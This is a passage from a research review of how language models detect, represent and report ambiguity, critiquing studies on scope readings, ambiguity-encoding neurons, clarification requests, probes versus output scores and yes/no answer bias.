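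A preference for one kind of story could explain both halves of this result. A story in which each child climbs a different tree matches the surface scope of "Every child climbed a tree" but the inverse scope of "A child climbed every tree". If the models simply assign higher probability to sentences about children and trees after that story, they will seem to prefer surface scope for the first sentence and inverse scope for the second without computing scope at all. The first sentence has a further problem, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge in discussing people. Its surface reading is also true if all the children climbed the same tree, so low surprisal after a same-tree story doesn't require the inverse reading.

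The comparison between languages is even weaker. Linguists have traditionally held that Chinese allows only surface scope, and Fang and colleagues report that two BERT models showed the human pattern, with inverse scope less likely in Chinese than in English. But they compared raw surprisal, which also depends on how well a model predicts the language in general. In BERT-large, the "every … a" sentences had a surprisal of 1.7 in English and 3.4 in Chinese after inverse-scope stories, and 1.4 and 4.0 after surface-scope stories. Within Chinese, then, this model favoured inverse scope, the opposite of the human pattern.

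Fang and colleagues also compared the models with native speakers and learners of both languages by scoring how closely their response distributions matched. For "every … a" sentences, the models most resembled English speakers who were learning Chinese. For "a … every" sentences, they most resembled native English speakers, although those speakers preferred surface scope and the models mostly didn't. A similarity score evidently doesn't show that a model and a person reached their responses in the same way.

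### Inference or a matching answer

Neither scope study tests whether a model averages over readings, because neither compares the model's answers about an ambiguous sentence with its answers about each reading. Cao and Schuler's experiment doesn't test whether models follow the noisy-channel rule either. Their larger models continued some sentences as if "that" were a typo, which agrees with the rule, but the experiment didn't measure the rule's two factors.

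A direct test of averaging could use clear versions of the sentence. If a model gives "Did any horse jump?" a "yes" with a probability of 0.55 after "Not all of the horses jumped" and 0.05 after "None of the horses jumped", and 0.35 after the ambiguous sentence, the implied weight of the "not-all" reading is

$$\frac{0.35 - 0.05}{0.55 - 0.05} = 0.6$$

One question can't test whether the answer is a weighted average of the two readings, since some weight would fit any answer between 0.05 and 0.55. But the same weight should also fit the answers to other questions. If the weight on the "not all" reading is 0.6, and the probability for one particular horse is 0.275 after the "not all" version and 0.05 after the "none" version, it should be $0.6 \times 0.275 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.185$ after the ambiguous sentence.

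A language model could pass even this test without weighing readings. If each person who wrote its training text answered from a single reading, and 60 per cent of them understood such sentences as "not all", their combined answers would follow the same formula. A model that had learned to predict those answers would follow it too. Scontras and Pearl face a similar problem with people. An endorsement rate of 80 per cent could mean that each person accepts the sentence 80 per cent of the time or that 80 per cent of people always accept it, and their model doesn't distinguish the two.

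Researchers could get stronger evidence by finding an internal state of the model that represents the weight of each reading, changing it, and checking whether the answers shift by the amount the formula predicts. In the horse example, raising the weight of "not all" from 0.6 to 0.9 should raise the probability of "yes" from 0.35 to 0.50 without changing the answers about the clear versions.

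## Ambiguous questions answered without mention of the ambiguity

The question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that replies "Scarlett Johansson" may have favoured the 2016 film from the start, in which case its answer matches its preferred reading. But if some internal state marked the question as ambiguous, the answer still doesn't match that state, because it treats the question as clear.

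A model may be able to represent both readings of a question without recognising that they conflict, or recognise the conflict without reporting the ambiguity. It shows that it can represent both readings if, for instance, it names the right actor whenever the question specifies the film. It shows that it can recognise the conflict if, for instance, it correctly judges that the question is ambiguous. It reports the ambiguity if it mentions both films in an ordinary reply or asks which one the user means. Hanna and Mueller found features for two parses in Pythia, which is evidence that the model represents both readings but not that it recognises the conflict.

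Most questions in this research are also underspecified, unlike "bank" or the telescope sentence. They leave out a detail such as the film, the year or the country, and a model might process them without forming separate readings at all. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) found a hint of this in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, where they trained small GPT-2 models on recipes and children's stories after merging pairs of words. The unrelated words "structure" and "marmalade" became the ambiguous "structalade", while "papaya" and "mango" became "papango", which is only general. The models' activations separated the two senses of words like "structalade" according to context, but kept a general representation for words like "papango". These models have six layers and answered no questions, so the result may not hold for larger models that answer them. If it does, such a model might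 have no separate readings to compare until it has to give an answer, such as an actor's name.

### How often models settle on one reading

In the best-known early study, *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), Liu and colleagues introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset with several types of ambiguity, and tested how ambiguity affects models' judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Liu's team concluded that the models didn't handle ambiguity properly, according to a summary by Regneri and colleagues.

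Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared recognition and reporting directly. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of factual questions in which annotators marked the ambiguous ones and rewrote each of those as several specific questions. Of the sample, 575 were ambiguous and 425 clear. Ten models answered every question and, in a separate test, judged whether it was ambiguous. The table gives the results for six of them, without any supporting text in the prompt:

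| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

The models almost never asked for clarification, but the evidence that they could detect the ambiguity is weaker than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4.1 classified three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also half of the clear ones. When each model's accuracy is averaged across the two kinds of question, the ten models score between about 51 and 62 per cent, and random judgments would score 50. Most of the models tend to label a question ambiguous when a prompt raises the possibility, which is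 partly a response bias.

The figures for clarification also need some care. Su and Cardie prompted the models to answer the question directly, which discourages asking. A second model then sorted the replies into refusals, clarifying questions and answers. Under its instructions, a reply that named one actor for each film would count as an ordinary answer, although it reports the ambiguity perfectly well. The study therefore shows that models rarely ask, but not how often they mention a second reading. (It also describes its Claude models as version 3.5 in the text and 4.5 in one table.)

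When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, GPT-4o classified only 62.4 per cent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous and stopped asking for clarification. The passages seem to have made questions look answerable, whether or not they had one intended answer.

A reply can also mention uncertainty and still settle on one reading. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash on 24 prompts about ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor who had been cold in two meetings. It judged that 9 of the 72 replies, collected in March 2025, preserved the uncertainty, while the other 63 used words like "maybe" but were organised around one interpretation.

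Yuan and colleagues used a strict criterion, counting any advice that presupposed a reading against the reply. Of the 72 replies, 29 failed a narrower test, under which a reply failed only if it gave a single account of what had happened. One researcher coded the replies, and Yuan and colleagues report no measure of agreement with a second coder. Still, their examples show why counting hedging words would overstate how often models report ambiguity.

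*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues about a shared task, with instructions such as "that but on the other side". The human participants rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to, even though a misunderstanding could surface later. Language models sometimes asked for clarification.

Answering on a guess can be sensible. Suppose a wrong answer causes the user 1 unit of trouble and a clarifying question causes 0.2. If the guessed reading has a probability of 0.9, answering immediately causes 0.1 units on average and is better than asking. If the probability is 0.6, it causes 0.4 and asking is better. Answering without asking is therefore not necessarily a mistake, even when the model has detected the ambiguity, though it could often avoid the problem by stating its reading, for example by adding "in the 2016 film".

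### Ambiguity-encoding neurons

The main evidence from inside models that they recognize ambiguity comes from Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. They studied three open, instruction-tuned models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B) on questions from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, whose questions depend on a time or place. Each ambiguous question had a clear version that added the missing detail. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?"

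For each question, they averaged the vectors of all $T$ tokens at layer 14 and trained a probe to tell the two kinds apart:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad P(\text{ambiguous}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, and $w$ contains one weight for each number in the vector. Zhang and colleagues call the vector's numbers neurons. They trained the probe on 400 questions of each kind and tested it on another 1,000 of each.

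To find the important neurons, the researchers ranked neurons by the size of their weights and added random noise to the top few. The probe's accuracy fell most sharply when they added noise to one neuron in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama. In each model, the same neurons were the most important for both datasets. New probes that used only these neurons did nearly as well as the originals.

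They then tried to change the models' behaviour. They computed a direction from ambiguous questions on which a model had abstained (by refusing or asking for clarification) and clear questions that it had answered. Next they added this direction to the vectors for 500 ambiguous questions that the model normally answered, changing either the selected neurons alone or more of the vector. GPT-4.1 judged whether the new replies were abstentions. The results on AmbigQA were:

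| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of selected neurons | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Probe accuracy, whole vector | 93.3% | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| Probe accuracy, selected neurons only | 90.3% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Accuracy of the best of four earlier methods | 59.5% | 60.3% | 55.8% |
| Abstentions after changing the selected neurons | 18.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% |
| Abstentions after changing 100 neurons | 38.4% | 58.2% | 28.8% |
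| Abstentions after changing the whole vector | 68.8% | 62.8% | 53.6% |

The opposite change made Llama answer 56.2 per cent of the questions on which it had abstained, and the other two models about 20 per cent of theirs.

The comparison with earlier methods is uneven because only the probe was trained on 800 labelled questions from the same dataset. Three of the earlier methods asked the model about the question in a prompt, with at most a few examples, and the fourth measured how much the model's uncertainty fell after it rewrote the question. A trained probe can use any difference between the two sets of questions, including differences unrelated to ambiguity.

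### Ambiguity or question length

The clear questions are rewrites with added detail, so they are usually longer and contain more names, dates and places. Zhang and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the length or the words of the question. Probes on the telescope sentences had a similar problem, because the ambiguous sentences could be identified from the last noun.

Length could even explain why a single neuron is enough. Some neurons in transformers take an enormous value at the first token, almost the same for every text, and stay near zero at the others. If that value is $C$, the neuron's average over the question is

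$$\bar{h}_i \approx \frac{C}{T}$$

With $C = 300$, a question of 10 tokens has an average of 30 and a rewrite of 15 tokens has an average of 20. A probe could recover the question's length from this average alone. If the selected neurons are of this kind, averaging may have produced the signal. Researchers could check this by looking at the neurons' values token by token.

Several results that seem to support an ambiguity signal would also fit a length signal. If the signal were length, the same neurons would stand out in both datasets, and probes trained on one dataset would work on the other, as they did. The signal would also be available very early. Gemma's single-neuron probe exceeded 90 per cent accuracy by layer 2, which is early for a model to have detected that an All-Star game could belong to more than one sport.

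Zhang and colleagues tested for false alarms on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset with mostly clear questions. The probes correctly labelled 89 to 99 per cent of them as clear. But quiz questions tend to be long and detailed, so a probe that detected only length would also pass. AmbigQA offers a better test because it includes questions that annotators considered clear without rewriting. A neuron that tracks ambiguity should separate these from the ambiguous ones even when both are short.

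The intervention results don't depend on the probe being right, but they have other gaps. The direction came from comparing abstentions with answers, so it may represent abstaining in general. The paper reports no test that changed the same number of other neurons. The TriviaQA check covered only the probe, so we don't know whether changing the neurons would also make a model abstain on clear questions.

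After a change to a few neurons in each model, Gemma declined to name Iraq's prime minister, citing a lack of real-time information, and Llama said that it couldn't search for a video. Neither reply mentioned a second reading. Only Mistral's came close, by saying that the answer depended on the context. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons can influence whether a model abstains, but it gives much weaker evidence that they represent ambiguity or that changing them makes models report it.

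### Ambiguity relative to what a model knows

All these studies use the annotators' labels, so a question counts as ambiguous for every model or for none. *What Is a Clarification?* challenges this. It separates world ambiguity, the number of correct answers that a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model can give. If $W(x)$ is the set of correct answers to question $x$ and $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$, the second set is

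$$M(x) = \{\, y \in W(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}$$

In practice, the probability has to be more than negligible. On this view, a model should abstain if $M(x)$ is empty, answer if it contains one answer, and ask for clarification if it contains several.

The study estimates $M(x)$ with a method called CircleClar, which needs only the model's replies. It first asks the model several times to list all plausible answers. For each candidate, such as Sterling Holloway, the model writes a more specific question that should have that answer, then answers the new question several times. CircleClar keeps the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and makes up at least a set share of the replies. A made-up candidate will often fail this test because the model doesn't give that answer again.

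To score the estimates, the researchers gave each model the datasets' own specific questions and recorded which ones it reliably answered. Across four models and three datasets, CircleClar's answer sets were the most accurate in 7 of the 12 combinations. But for GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, they exactly matched the reference set for only 19.9 per cent of 1,000 AmbigQA questions, although errors in the dataset probably account for some of the mismatches. Most earlier methods of detecting ambiguity performed close to chance at identifying questions that were ambiguous for a particular model.

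On this view, a model that can answer only one reading of a question doesn't diverge by giving that answer alone. But a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure to mention ambiguity that Su and Cardie observed. In their tests without supporting text, GPT-4.1 correctly answered every specific version of 21.4 per cent of the 575 ambiguous questions, or about 123. It could therefore answer at least two readings of each of these, yet it asked for clarification on only about two questions.

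The proposed rule for when to answer seems too permissive. Someone may know that there are several *Jungle Book* films without knowing who was in each. That person can still recognise the ambiguity, and a bare "Scarlett Johansson" would be a bad answer for a user who meant the 1967 film. The researchers acknowledge that $M(x)$ leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer. CircleClar also can't distinguish knowledge from an error that the model repeats consistently.

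### Small changes to the question

CircleClar has the model rewrite the question so that each rewrite has one answer. Some other methods have a model paraphrase the question and then check whether the answers vary. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that a model may settle on one reading while paraphrasing an ambiguous question, which removes the ambiguity before anyone has measured it.

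The method makes small changes to the question by fixed rules. It replaces words with dictionary synonyms, expands "Who's" to "Who is", turns "Who" into "Which person", or adds an opening such as "Hey so". A second version uses the model's internal states to choose which words to change. The method then collects answers to the original question and its variants and measures how much the answers differ.

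These rules depend partly on meaning because they take synonyms from a word's most frequent sense in the dictionary. Replacing an ambiguous noun could therefore settle which sense is meant. Even so, in a direct comparison on questions about images, the fixed changes were better than a language model's paraphrases for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. The AUC, here the chance that an ambiguous question scores higher than a clear one, was 0.708 with the fixed changes and 0.637 with the paraphrases.

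Across three model families, the better version of the method scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on the two text datasets, where 0.5 is chance. The best competing scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. On one set of questions about images, the better version reached 0.79. The method is an improvement, but it would still misjudge many text questions.

With Gemma-3-27B, the method missed 164 ambiguous image questions. In 154 of these, it was unclear which object the question referred to. For 69 of those 154, the model gave at most two different answers across all the variants. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes commits to one prominent object. We would expect stable answers from a model with a strong preferred reading, so the method is weakest where a confident single answer is most likely to hide an ambiguity.

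It also responds to instability from other causes. Chen and colleagues showed Qwen3-4B its own answers to the variants and asked it to give a single answer. On AmbigQA, accuracy rose by 14.3 percentage points for ambiguous questions and by 18.1 for clear ones, so the model's answers to many clear questions had evidently been unstable too.

### Written reasoning and multiple answers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can mention a second reading there. Saparina and Lapata (2025) tested whether models do this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. They asked versions of Qwen3 to consider different interpretations of a request and then list up to five, each with its own answer. One dataset, Abg-CoQA, contains questions about short passages. Another, Ambrosia, contains requests that a model must turn into database queries. A typical Ambrosia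 request is "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. On the ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions, the reasoning version of the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, listed all the valid answers 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent for the ordinary version. On Ambrosia, the reasoning version did worse, with 12.2 per cent compared with 18.3 per cent. Saparina and Lapata read the reasoning and found that the models often kept returning to one interpretation of an Abg-CoQA question instead of considering others, even though the prompt had asked for alternatives.

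They then trained the 4-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The training data contained only valid answers, with no written interpretations. Let $S$ be the total similarity between the model's answers and the valid ones after the best one-to-one matching. The reward was

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{S}{\text{number of valid answers}}, \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{S}{\text{number of answers given}}$$

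For an ambiguous question with two valid answers, a model earns 0.5 for listing one and 1 for listing both. A model that lists both and adds two wrong answers still earns 1, because the scoring for ambiguous questions doesn't penalise extra answers. For a clear question, a model that gives a correct answer and a wrong one earns 0.5.

The table compares the 4-billion-parameter model before and after this training with a copy that learned directly from example outputs:

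| | Prompt only | Training on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA: all valid answers found, ambiguous questions | 45.5% | 20.3% | 61.0% |
| Abg-CoQA: share of listed answers that are correct, clear questions | 40.6% | 70.6% | 40.7% |
| Ambrosia: all valid answers found, ambiguous questions | 3.8% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| Ambrosia: share of listed answers that are correct, clear questions | 18.8% | 74.7% | 74.7% |

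Reinforcement learning produced the most complete lists of answers on both datasets. After reinforcement learning on Ambrosia, the model also found all valid answers for 49.1 per cent of the requests in a third dataset it had not trained on, compared with 9.1 per cent after training on examples.

Clear questions greatly outnumber ambiguous ones in the original data, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they made up three quarters of the training set. Without this step, the share of ambiguous questions with complete answers fell from 61.0 to 15.5 per cent on Abg-CoQA and from 74.1 to 9.2 per cent on Ambrosia. A model trained mostly on clear questions can earn high rewards by always giving a single answer, which may be one reason ordinary assistants do so.

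The most relevant test of mismatch is whether each stated interpretation fits the answer paired with it. Three annotators judged 172 such pairs from 60 ambiguous examples and found a fit in 90.0 per cent of cases for Abg-CoQA and 91.7 per cent for Ambrosia. In some failures, the model gave a valid interpretation but then named a different person from the one the interpretation implied, or wrote a query that didn't match it. Users can see these mismatches because the reply contains both the interpretation and the answer.

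The interpretation may not have determined the answer, even when the two fit well. The model writes the interpretation first, but it could already favour an answer and produce an interpretation to match. Editing the written interpretation and checking whether the answer changes would help to settle this. The lists also don't show which readings the model considered in its reasoning and then dropped.

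### Listing answers or asking

Saparina and Lapata compared their model, which lists possible answers, with ACT, a method that trains models to ask for clarification. On Abg-CoQA, their model's answers were on average 83.0 per cent similar to the correct ones, compared with 75.1 per cent for ACT. They suggest that listing answers can be more effective than asking. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of listing answers, because ACT also used an older 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, and a simulated user.

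Listing several answers saves the user a turn but makes them read more and reject the wrong ones. On clear Abg-CoQA questions, fewer than half of the listed answers were correct, and training hardly changed that figure. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving additional interpretations is better than silently committing to the wrong one. That is reasonable if the user checks the list, but additional database queries don't help if a program runs the first one without checking.

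Asking for clarification adds a turn even when the model's first guess would have been right. But it scales better with the number of readings, because one question can rule out many of them. Saparina and Lapata set their limit at five interpretations and suggest that clarification may be more suitable beyond that. Their ambiguous questions had just over two answers on average. The ambiguous AmbigQA questions in Su and Cardie's sample averaged 4.3 specific versions, so many would approach or exceed the limit.

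## Correct internal verdicts and biased yes-or-no answers

When a question has one known answer, researchers can compare that answer with a model's internal states, output scores and reply to find the stage at which a correct verdict is lost. Most inputs in these studies are unambiguous, so a wrong reply is an error rather than a different reading. The biases still matter for ambiguous prompts, because a model that leans towards "yes" may do so whether the question is about a logical conclusion or about who had the telescope. The corrections are harder to apply to ambiguous prompts, since most rely on known answers and the telescope sentence has no known answer.

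Models can be biased towards either "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models in English, German and Polish, and found that putting questions in a yes-or-no format significantly changed the responses. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises the English results as a bias towards "no", the opposite of the human tendency to agree. In its own tests, some models strongly favoured "yes" and others strongly favoured "no".

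### A model that always answered YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually a reversed negation. The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50 per cent.

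Its output scores were more informative than its answers. For each conclusion, Villuri and colleagues calculated the margin between the two logits:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

The model answers YES whenever the margin $m$ is above zero, as it was in all 1,200 cases. But a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 88.7 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.887).

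Six invented margins show how a model can rank conclusions well and still answer badly:

| | Margins | Correct with a threshold of 0 | Correct with a threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid conclusions | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Invalid conclusions | 2.2, 1.0, 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

There are nine ways to pair a valid conclusion with an invalid one. The valid one has the higher margin in eight of them, so the ranking score is 8/9, or about 0.889. In the exception, the valid conclusion has a margin of 2.0 and the invalid one has a margin of 2.2. Moving the threshold doesn't affect the score, because the margins stay the same. It also can't fix the last error, because any threshold that puts 2.0 on the YES side puts 2.2 there too.

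Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold to the real margins. They fitted it on conclusions from 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining structure, and repeated this for each one. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81.0 per cent. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, so YES had to be about 19 times as probable as NO before a conclusion counted as valid. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

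Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9 per cent. The order of the margins changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins with and without the examples.

Anyone who can see the two output scores can get 81 per cent of the verdicts right without looking inside the model, so the result points to a misplaced threshold and not to hidden knowledge. Similarly, we can't tell from Pythia's identical answers to Hanna and Mueller's questions whether its margins ranked them correctly. A "Yes"-promoting feature like those in Gemma could also raise every margin without changing their order.

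Villuri and colleagues tested how general the problem was by varying the phrasing, answer labels and option order in five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). Some relation of this kind is inevitable, because a large enough shift makes every answer the same. The more informative result is that the ranking scores varied much less than accuracy did.

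The correction has two limits. A threshold fitted to one phrasing worked less well on others, with accuracy between 63 and 75 per cent where the average margins were far apart. When the labels were arbitrary letters instead of words like YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's ranking score fell as low as 0.03 for one order of the options. This means the model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

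### What the probe added

Villuri and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal vectors, again testing each one on a structure it hadn't seen. These are the ranking scores:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between YES and NO | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the smallest model, the probe was also more accurate than the corrected margin (89.8 against 81.0 per cent), so the internal states contained information that the margin lacked. In the larger models, the difference was about one percentage point. The 4-billion-parameter model made 82 errors, and the probe gave the correct verdict on 52 of them (63.4 per cent). But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0 per cent, against the model's 93.2, which implies that the probe misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model had judged correctly.

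Part of the probe's success came from the conclusions themselves. A probe still scored 0.817 when the model had seen no premises, perhaps because negated sentences often sound less plausible. For invalid conclusions that used the same words but swapped the roles of two things, the score was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so most of that signal depended on the logic.

A second task ruled out any effect of plausibility. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position, and each false position was the true endpoint of another path. The smallest model again answered YES to everything. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, the largest advantage for a probe in the study. On longer paths the scores were 0.538 and 0.581, which suggests that the model had barely computed the position. Probes were therefore most useful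 where the model had done part of the computation.

Some answers were counted as wrong because they lacked a YES or NO, rather than because of a bad verdict or a bad threshold. Qwen3-8B scored 84.8 per cent when it could reply freely, below the 4-billion-parameter model, because 113 of its replies contained neither word. Restricting it to those two words raised its score to 94.3 per cent.

Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions instead of judging them. In that setting, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. A probe that predicts errors in free text may therefore only be detecting that the answer looks incomplete.

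### Values lost in long prompts

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied what they call procedural hallucinations, in which a model misreports a value stated in its prompt. One prompt assigns "apple" to a first key and "banana" to a second, with long stretches of filler after each, and the model must give the first key's value. The researchers repeated the wrong value 12 times in the filler to provoke errors. In a harder version, a single key is given three values in turn, and the model must give the first.

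The researchers set aside replies that weren't one of the roughly 50 candidate words. For the remaining errors, they checked whether a probe on the last layer could recover the right word, where guessing would succeed about 2 per cent of the time. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were:

| Task and length of each filler stretch | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 256 tokens | 20.0% | 73.9% |
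| Two keys, 512 tokens | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| One key with three values, 256 tokens | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One key with three values, 512 tokens | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The 73.9 per cent figure is the highest of the four. In the other conditions, the probe failed on most of the errors, so the right word may often have been missing from the last layer too, at least in a form that a simple probe can read.

Karim and colleagues argue that a probe that outperforms a model's output proves that the model isn't using information it has, but they compare the probe only with the model's top-ranked word, not its full set of scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to this kind of inference. In a yes-or-no version, "no" always scores 0, while "yes" scores −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't, so the model always answers "no".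 A probe could be right on every question the model gets wrong, but so could a check of whether the score for "yes" is above −1.5. The information reached the output scores, and the errors again come from the threshold.

Karim and colleagues ran a causal test by copying the output of one block at a time from a successful run, where the filler was random, into a failing run, where the wrong value was repeated. Copying the outputs of some late attention blocks moved the scores towards the right word, by up to 36 per cent of the difference between the two runs. Copying those of several late feed-forward blocks moved the scores the other way, and the researchers conclude that these blocks corrupt the answer. That doesn't follow, because if the feed-forward blocks had caused the failure, replacing their outputs with those from a successful run should have helped.

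With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised accuracy on the two-key task from 0 to 99.8 per cent. But this gives the model the value again, close to the question, so the improvement isn't evidence that the value was already in the last layer. Karim and colleagues describe two controls, one that repeats an irrelevant statement and one that repeats the wrong value, but report results for neither.

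### Detecting an error and answering correctly

A probe can detect something other than the answer almost perfectly. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) replaced an earlier result in arithmetic problems of two to four steps with a wrong one, for example by adding 1. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In all five cases, a probe separated the altered problems from the clean ones with an AUC above 0.98.

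The controls for this result are good. The probe's score barely changed on problems whose variants it had never seen, and it stayed above 0.91 on types of error that were absent from its training. However, the probe was no better than chance at predicting which inserted errors would make the final answer wrong, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53.

The probe only detected that the context contained a mistake, although the title suggests that the models knew the answer and didn't say it. A reader can notice that a sum looks wrong without knowing the right total. The probe's poor prediction of which errors were harmful is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers trained it to give every altered problem a high score, harmful error or not. The models also solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the clean problems, so there were few correct answers for an inserted error to spoil.

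In one intervention, Goel and colleagues had the model redo the altered step. The probe then flagged 32 to 39 per cent of the problems, down from 96 to 100 per cent, but accuracy didn't improve correspondingly. They claim only that the models' states contain the error signal, not that the signal influences the answer.

### Errors that one threshold can't repair

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested models on questions whose prompts contradict common sense, such as a story about a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Each question has one correct answer, but the model has to choose between the text and common sense, much as it does when context favours an unusual reading of an ambiguous word. On 80 such questions, eight instruction-tuned models gave the right yes-or-no answer 35.0 to 52.5 per cent of the time, while probes of their internal activations were right at least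 96.9 per cent of the time.

Here recalibrating the output scores of Qwen2.5-7B left most of the errors in place. A likely reason is that common sense favours "yes" for some questions and "no" for others. The margin for question $i$ might be

$$m_i = e_i + c_i + b$$

where $e_i$ comes from the evidence in the text, $c_i$ from common sense, and $b$ is a constant lean towards one answer. A new threshold can cancel $b$, but not $c_i$, which differs from question to question. An ambiguous sentence with one more plausible reading could have the same problem, so correcting for a general "yes" bias wouldn't necessarily make the answer match the reading that the syntax favours.

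Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3 per cent when asked whether one thing caused another, but 98.8 per cent when asked to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The higher score indicates that the model could use the evidence in the text to answer correctly.

The probe's result is harder to interpret. Each question was paired with a version that swapped cause and effect, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label the probe learned was partly confounded with the question's format. Probes trained on one wording averaged only 67.2 per cent accuracy on other wordings.

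Their causal test has a similar weakness. They took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong and, for each, replaced the model's layer 27 vector at the last token with the one from a matching question that agreed with common sense. This corrected 57.1 per cent of the answers. But the model has only 28 layers, so the new vector largely determined the output. Because that vector came from a different question, the test doesn't show that the original vector contained the right answer.

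Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap for user requests in *Structured but Silent*. They sorted the requests into eight classes according to whether they needed outside information, further processing or an action such as a booking. Probes on four models identified the right class 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time, but the models did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words. As in the study of ambiguity-encoding neurons, the comparison is uneven, because the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests while the prompts contained four examples.

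### What changes during training

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then instruction-tune it, and often add preference training, which uses judgments of which answers are better. Villuri and colleagues conjecture that this last stage might make the model's answers drift away from what it computes, because people reward fluent, confident and agreeable answers and nothing in the process directly supervises the model's internal states.

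The study's measurements count against this explanation of the "yes" bias, because the pretrained version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES nearly every time, before any instruction or preference training. Its average margin was 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and its ranking score was 0.91. The pretrained 4-billion-parameter version had almost no offset and scored 91.4 per cent. The small model's offset was larger after tuning, at 4.6, but the prompts had different formats, so it's unclear whether tuning made the bias worse.

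Ravulapalli and Chadha followed both the internal signal and the answer through training. Their prompts list several pairs of names and tasks, add some distracting text, and ask for the task that belongs to one of the names. They tested Pythia-1.4B at different points in its pretraining, with 400 prompts of six pairs each:

| Training step | Wrong answers | Wrong answers on which the probe was right |
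|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 (23%) |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 (23%) |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 (51%) |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 (83%) |

The internal signal improved much faster than the answers during pretraining, so the gap between them grew even though pretraining doesn't reward agreeable replies. The increase is large, but the exact percentages are hard to compare because the probe used a different layer at each step.

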